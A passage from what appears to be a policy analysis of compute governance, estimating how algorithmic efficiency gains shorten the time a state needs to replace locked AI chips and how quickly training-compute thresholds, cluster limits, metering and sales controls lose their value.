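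If a model that runs on a personal computer can do the job, t0 is close to zero. In *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to reach open models of this size in less than a year.

### Common errors

The examples below use t0 = 5 years and no fixed delay, so the correct effective rebuild time is 1.26 years at f = 3 and 0.80 years at f = 10.

**Counting efficiency twice.** Many sources report "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. An analyst who lets the state's effective compute grow and also divides the requirement by f counts the same gain twice. If f is 3, the calculation effectively uses 9, and the answer drops from 1.26 years to 0.82. If f is set to 1, the number of chips needed should stay constant from year to year. If it still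 falls, the spreadsheet includes another efficiency gain.

Distillation can cause the same error less obviously. Analysts who measure f usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the data include such models, the estimated rate already reflects this saving, so discounting further because the state can distil counts it twice.

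**Mixing hardware gains into f.** CNAS estimates that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or a factor of about 4 a year. That rate includes cheaper hardware, and dividing by 1.35 to remove the hardware gains leaves about 3. For a state that cannot buy newer chips, using 4 instead of 3 understates the rebuild time, giving 1.10 years instead of 1.26. A rate derived from prices or costs in dollars is a sign of this error. The error usually distorts the result less than the others do, except when the rate comes from inference prices.

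If the state really does get better chips each year, the gain belongs in the deliveries. Suppose the computing power it receives grows by a factor h each year. It is ready when

(h^t − 1) / ln h = t0 × f^(−t)

If the state's deliveries grow as fast as the world's chip sales, h is 2.5. The effective rebuild time then falls from 1.26 years to 1.01 at f = 3, and from 5 years to 1.9 at f = 1, so growing deliveries shorten it most for a state that gets few efficiency gains.

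An analyst can overestimate the rebuild time by using a frontier rate, measured on the best models of their day, for a state that only has to match an existing model. If the analyst uses a factor of 3 and the true catch-up rate is 10, the estimate is 1.26 years instead of 0.80, and defenders think they have over five months more than they do. The analyst can find this error by checking whether the source tracked the most capable models over time or the cheapest models at a fixed score.

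The opposite mistake is to calculate a catch-up rate from two models released close together. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, this gives an f of 5^12, or about 244 million. The formula still gives a believable answer of nine weeks, so an analyst should always check f itself, even when the result looks reasonable.

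Assuming that all chips go to one training run makes the rebuild time look too short. An analyst who counts only the 84,000 chip-days of V4-Flash's pre-training gets a t0 of 0.72 years instead of 5, and an effective rebuild time of 0.44 years instead of 1.26. A compute requirement equal to the published FLOP count of a finished model is a sign of this mistake. Denain and Wu found that the training runs behind finished models took between a tenth and a quarter of what three companies spent on research compute.

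The same error can make a country's existing chips look more useful than they are. According to the AI Chip Users explorer, OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its customers. A state that takes over a company's unlocked chips must switch off the services running on them before it can train on all of them. A government in a crisis may do that, but the analyst should state that assumption explicitly.

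The formula treats f as constant. If f is instead 10 for six months, until other countries cut the state off, and 2 afterwards, the effective rebuild time rises from 0.80 to 1.07 years. With a fixed delay of one year, the increase is larger, from 1.27 to 1.69 years, because more of the rebuild period comes after the cutoff.

Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a developer's compute to add about a year to its lead times, so growth in compute may slow. If it does, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right that larger training runs account for much of the measured progress, f will fall even for a state with full access to everyone's research.

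A state with few chips might do better than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a lasting compute limit might develop algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories do now.

Catch-up can also slow down as the state gets closer to its target. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind a leader that has stopped. In the illustrative calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. These help less as the gap closes, so it needs twelve months to catch up. This slowdown matters more for a state trying to match a locked frontier model that nobody outside has equalled than for one seeking a capability that many developers already have.

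The formula also leaves out memory. At f = 30, the 6,360 H800s needed today fall to seven after two years, too few to hold the roughly 4 TB that training V4-Flash takes. Replacing the formula with a monthly table fixes this. Each month's requirement is the previous month's multiplied by f^(−1/12), using the f that applies in that month, but never less than the number of chips the model's memory requires. The state is ready in the first month its deliveries reach the requirement.

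## Judging how long a hardware safeguard keeps its value

A lock on AI chips is useful as long as a state without the keys takes longer to replace the chips than other people take to react. The effective rebuild times calculated so far are for a state that starts rebuilding today. A state that breaks with the other keyholders in two years will start with two more years of published methods, so it will need fewer chips.

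The table gives the effective rebuild time in months, excluding the training run, for the earlier example of a state that waits half a year for its first chips and would need five years of H800 deliveries at today's requirement. However far the compute requirement falls, the state needs at least 50 H800s, because training V4-Flash takes roughly 4 TB of memory.

| f | Starts today | Starts in one year | Starts in two years | Starts in three years |
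|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.8 | 12.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 9.8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

At f = 10, the delay the lock provides shrinks by more than a third in the first year. After two years, the remaining delay is almost entirely the wait for the first chips.

An analyst can turn this into a shelf life. Suppose the people who would resist a takeover need D years to respond, for example to win a court case or organise sanctions. The lock still gives them enough time if the state breaks away within the next S years, where

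S = ln(t0 / (D − L)) / ln f − D

In the example, if D is nine months, S is about two years at f = 3, under seven months at f = 10 and under two months at f = 30. If D is no longer than the fixed delay L, the lock gives enough time however much algorithms improve. Delaying the first chips is therefore a more durable safeguard than cutting yearly deliveries. A hidden reserve of unlocked chips removes that delay, so finding such reserves is very important.

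All this assumes the state wants a fixed capability. A lock can remain useful for much longer against a state that has to keep up with the most advanced AI, because the compute that state needs grows.

### Which safeguards can be updated

Better algorithms weaken every hardware safeguard, but the people who run some of them can compensate.

| Safeguard | What better algorithms do | Can its operators compensate? |
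|---|---|---|
| Multi-keyholder lock | The state needs fewer unlocked chips to replace the locked ones | No, because the change happens outside the lock |
| Training-compute threshold | A permitted run produces a more capable model | Yes, by lowering the threshold |
| Size limit on unmonitored clusters | A permitted cluster can train a more capable model | Yes, until the limit reaches ordinary computers |
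| On-chip metering | Each counted operation yields more capability | Yes, with smaller allowances, but only on metered chips |
| Controls on chip sales | Chips already sold, and weaker chips still on sale, can do more | Only for future sales |

### How fast a threshold decays

A training-compute threshold fails when a permitted run can produce the capability it was meant to prevent. If the compute needed for that capability falls by a factor of f each year, a threshold set M times below today's requirement lasts ln M / ln f years.

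| Threshold set below the danger level by | f = 3 | f = 10 | f = 30 | f = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 years | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, so the margin between that amount and a regulatory threshold is also a guess. If the capability takes a tenth of the compute regulators believed, a threshold with a supposed margin of 100 has a real margin of 10, and it lasts half as long if compute requirements fall at a constant rate.

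The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and gives its developer extra duties. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the Act allows updates to this threshold but contains no formula for them, and that no one independently checks the compute figures developers report. Ansari also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 because frontier training compute doubles about every six months.

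Raising a training-compute threshold makes sense if its purpose is to single out the largest developers, but a threshold meant to limit capability should fall. By the usual formula, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25, and pre-training V4-Flash took a quarter of the threshold. A regulator with both aims needs two thresholds, one that rises and one that falls.

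*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international limits, of which only four name any thresholds. Their bans on training begin at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. The highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Compute requirements would take 6.3 years to fall by that factor at f = 3, and three years at f = 10.

Two of the proposals also cap cluster speed, one at 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10^20 (about 100,000). At peak speed, a cluster at the lower cap would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, while one at the higher cap would need under four months. A speed cap gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run, but f shrinks that time too.

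### The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose

The lowest of these limits, 10^24 FLOP, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that can plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Coups are not their main concern, but algorithmic progress weakens their limits as it weakens a lock.

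| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 FLOP or more, up to those limits | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent speed or memory, in one cluster | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

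Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but would struggle to train a banned one.

Pre-training V4-Flash took only 2.5 times the compute permitted for new models, a margin that disappears in ten months at f = 3 and in five at f = 10. The limit on older models may already be generous. The last phase of DeepSeek-R1's training took 41,000 chip-hours, which is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or half the limit, even if the chips worked as fast as they did when training V3. Inspectors could still refuse such a run, but only if they recognised how much the method could achieve.

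Scher and colleagues assume that compute requirements fall threefold each year (f = 3) and conclude that the size of cluster requiring monitoring must fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors can find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think it may become quite difficult below 100. They suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight, but they do not want governments to monitor home computers, even if that were possible.

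The memory limit may last longer, because better methods have cut calculation faster than they have cut memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, and training V4-Flash takes about three times that. Running a model takes much less memory, and a compressed V4-Pro would fit into a permitted cluster. A state could therefore screen messages on many small clusters. The 500 GB200s in the earlier example, at roughly two and a half H100s each, would fill about 84 clusters of six chips, all under the limit. The agreement deliberately permits the use of existing models, so its cluster limit does little against surveillance.

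The agreement's rules for updating the numbers matter more than the starting values. In an emergency, a director can immediately change the thresholds, the cluster limit and the list of forbidden research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto. Review conferences take place every three years. Between conferences, the compute requirement would fall 27-fold at f = 3 and 1,000-fold at f = 10, so most updates would have to be made through the emergency power, and a single veto would bring back the old, weaker limit.

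A safer default would be a limit that falls on a fixed schedule unless the council votes to stop it. The expiring rules in the FlexHEG design work on the same principle.

### Metering and chip sales

A meter on a chip counts the operations the chip performs, and better algorithms don't make that count less accurate. The keyholders can offset the gain in capability by cutting allowances by about 9% a month at f = 3 and 17% at f = 10. Lawful users with a fixed job would lose little if they adopted the better algorithms, because they would also need fewer operations.

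Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale. Cloud companies' billing records, which already show how many chips each customer uses, are in the most mature class. On-chip metering is in the second-lowest class, "requires R&D". The cheapest way to build it would reuse the performance counters already in H100s, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, so anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. Ansari suggests using the counters first, where cloud companies cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors later for more demanding cases.

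He argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than make it impossible. That is sensible between states that inspect one another and fear being caught, but it helps much less against a government that has openly seized a data centre.

Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Over the shortest total, five and a half years, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would shrink to 24 at f = 3. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but a metering programme that starts now is unlikely to protect against today's capabilities, so it has to target capabilities that will still take a lot of compute in the 2030s. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could retrofit existing chips within one to two years if governments already knew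 where the chips were.

Chip sales controls have the opposite problem, in that they work immediately but don't cover chips already sold. At f = 3, a state's 1,000 unlocked H800s will be able to do work a year from now that takes 3,000 today. If every new chip were locked from now on and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the unlocked share would fall to 16% in two years, but each unlocked chip still working could do nine times as much as it can today. This supports Scher and colleagues' view that the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, and that monitoring only new chips is not enough.

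### What governments can do, and what it costs

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He rates the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, and continued algorithmic progress as "Almost Impossible" to reverse, because governments can't make everyone forget a published method. He thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He sees no measurable point of no return, so he recommends acting early.

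Lowering thresholds is the easiest response in theory, but each reduction covers more universities and small companies whose models are harmless, and developers who planned a training run under the old limit will object.

Monitoring smaller clusters costs more because there are more sites to inspect. The inspections also become more intrusive as the size limit falls, until they reach people's own computers.

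Updatable locks let keyholders tighten the rules without replacing the chips. But a majority of keyholders acting in bad faith could use the same update channel to loosen the rules, and attackers will target the channel. Updates also don't affect unlocked chips, so they can't restore the delay that better algorithms have taken away.

**Guarding algorithms and weights** can lower f directly. If leading developers stopped publishing and f for the state fell from 10 to 5, the state's effective rebuild time in the first example would rise from 12 months to 14.5. Complete isolation, with f at 2, would raise it to 22 months. But secrecy also keeps methods from academic researchers and people who build defences, and distillation through resellers would undo some of the benefit.

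**Restricting research** is meant to lower f for everyone. If it reduced f from 3 to 1.5, a threshold with a margin of 100 would last eleven years instead of four. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more capable or cheaper general-purpose models, on training across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. They would leave alone most research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 relevant researchers, few enough for governments to track through interviews and employment records. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

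They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they see no other way to keep the thresholds meaningful. Barnett agrees that a government would need some limits of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He adds that the limits would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research, because governments can interview human researchers but not every running copy of a model.

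Slowing chip supply has a modest direct effect, since halving deliveries delays the rebuild by at most 7.6 months at f = 3. It may also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress as depending on experimental compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If ideas get harder to find in such a model, f drifts towards 1 once experimental compute stops growing. The model leaves out researchers' labour, so it holds only if compute is the main bottleneck. Barnett made a similar point in his study of algorithmic innovation, but about half of the methods he examined needed no more than eight H100s.

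A general slowdown in chip production would deprive everyone of useful AI, so Scher and colleagues would let production continue at a rate that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. Slow production also has a drawback for locks, because locked chips take longer to replace unlocked ones.

If lawful owners held most of the world's compute in locked chips, a state replacing its own locked chips would have little compute by comparison. Barnett recommends discouraging direct sales to small buyers and renting them cloud access instead, so that chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track. This makes secret projects harder. If the chips have no locks, it also makes a coup easier, because a government has fewer buildings to seize. Chips should therefore be locked before they are concentrated, or at least at the same time.

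### Objections and replies

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is the wrong thing to control, because a weapon's danger depends on what it can do and how someone uses it, and a small model trained for one task can be very dangerous. They report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on small computers about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers, and note that DeepSeek trained R1 on chips that complied with American export controls.

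Face recognition and drone targeting can run on small models, so no lock on data-centre chips will stop a government from using them. Some other dangerous uses still need a lot of compute. Screening 2 billion messages a day with long reasoning takes about 10,000 chips by the earlier estimate, and a lock can delay that. Export controls left R1's developer, a strong one, with enough hardware, which is a reason to count usable compute instead of trusting a limit on chip performance.

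Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, and use regularly updated tests to decide when controls should change. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas compute can be measured in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines the two approaches by keeping a compute threshold as the trigger and recalibrating it with tests of finished models. Regulators would be free to revise the threshold quickly.

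Gupta and Reddie's argument that US controls became open to bargaining because the United States never defined the harm it wanted to prevent is harder to answer. The Commerce Department issued a worldwide framework for AI exports in January 2025 and announced its withdrawal within four months. That December, the government authorised sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. An analyst who models only algorithmic progress will miss policy changes like these, which can suddenly shorten the time a state needs to replace locked chips.

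If leaders stay ahead, as the earlier argument holds, the decay in a safeguard's value would also matter less. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may stay cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have time to act before defenders have fixed everything.

The most serious objection to the stronger responses is that they concentrate power. A government that tracks every chip, interviews researchers and decides who may train a model has tools a would-be dictator would want. Scher and colleagues accept that someone could abuse their agreement, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several states.

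*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier paper from the same institute, is less reassuring. Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios for the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship. They rate both a coordinated halt and the current light-touch approach "Mid", and only an American national project "High". They favour a halt mainly because they think it lowers a different risk, that of losing control of AI.

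Research limits may be a poor way to extend the life of a lock meant to prevent a coup, because the researchers under surveillance would be among the people best able to notice a secret government project and warn others. If a country adopts such limits anyway, the body that enforces them should be independent of the government that the lock restrains, and courts and foreign keyholders should be able to see its decisions.

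### A review routine

The compute requirement can halve in a few months, so an estimate older than that may be badly wrong. Scher and colleagues propose that states update their chip registers every 90 days, and the same interval suits most of the numbers below. The triggers are judgements that an analyst can adjust.

| What to recheck | How often | Finding that should trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
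| Training compute of the cheapest model with the capability | Every three months and after each major open-weight release | It has halved since the last estimate |
| The factor f | Every six months | New models match old ones with less compute than the high factor predicts |
| Chips needed to do the job with a finished model | Every three months | The state's unlocked chips could do a harmful part of the job |
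| Unlocked chips in the country, and yearly deliveries | Every three months | Purchases that nobody can explain, or a stock of half the requirement |
| Largest training run across separate sites | Every six months | A successful run above 10^24 FLOP |
| Access to new methods and models | After any change in policy or publishing | Open releases stop or resume, or a supplier returns |
| The lock and its keyholders | Every year and after any reported attack | Someone defeats the lock, or two keyholders come under one authority |

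Ho and colleagues give a second direct check on f, in addition to the line through the lowest-compute models described earlier. This check holds training compute constant and measures how much capability has risen. The analyst should run both checks, because a gain that appears in only one may come from a single unusual model or a poor compute estimate. Tests change over time, so it helps to run a fixed set of questions on every new model.

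After each review, the analyst should recalculate the shelf life S and compare it with the time needed to change the safeguard. In the example where D is nine months, S is about two years at f = 3, so if a new law takes a year, the government has about a year before it must start drafting. At f = 10, S is under seven months, so the law would come too late even if drafting began now. The government should still start immediately and use quicker measures in the meantime, such as seizing undeclared chips or tightening sales controls.
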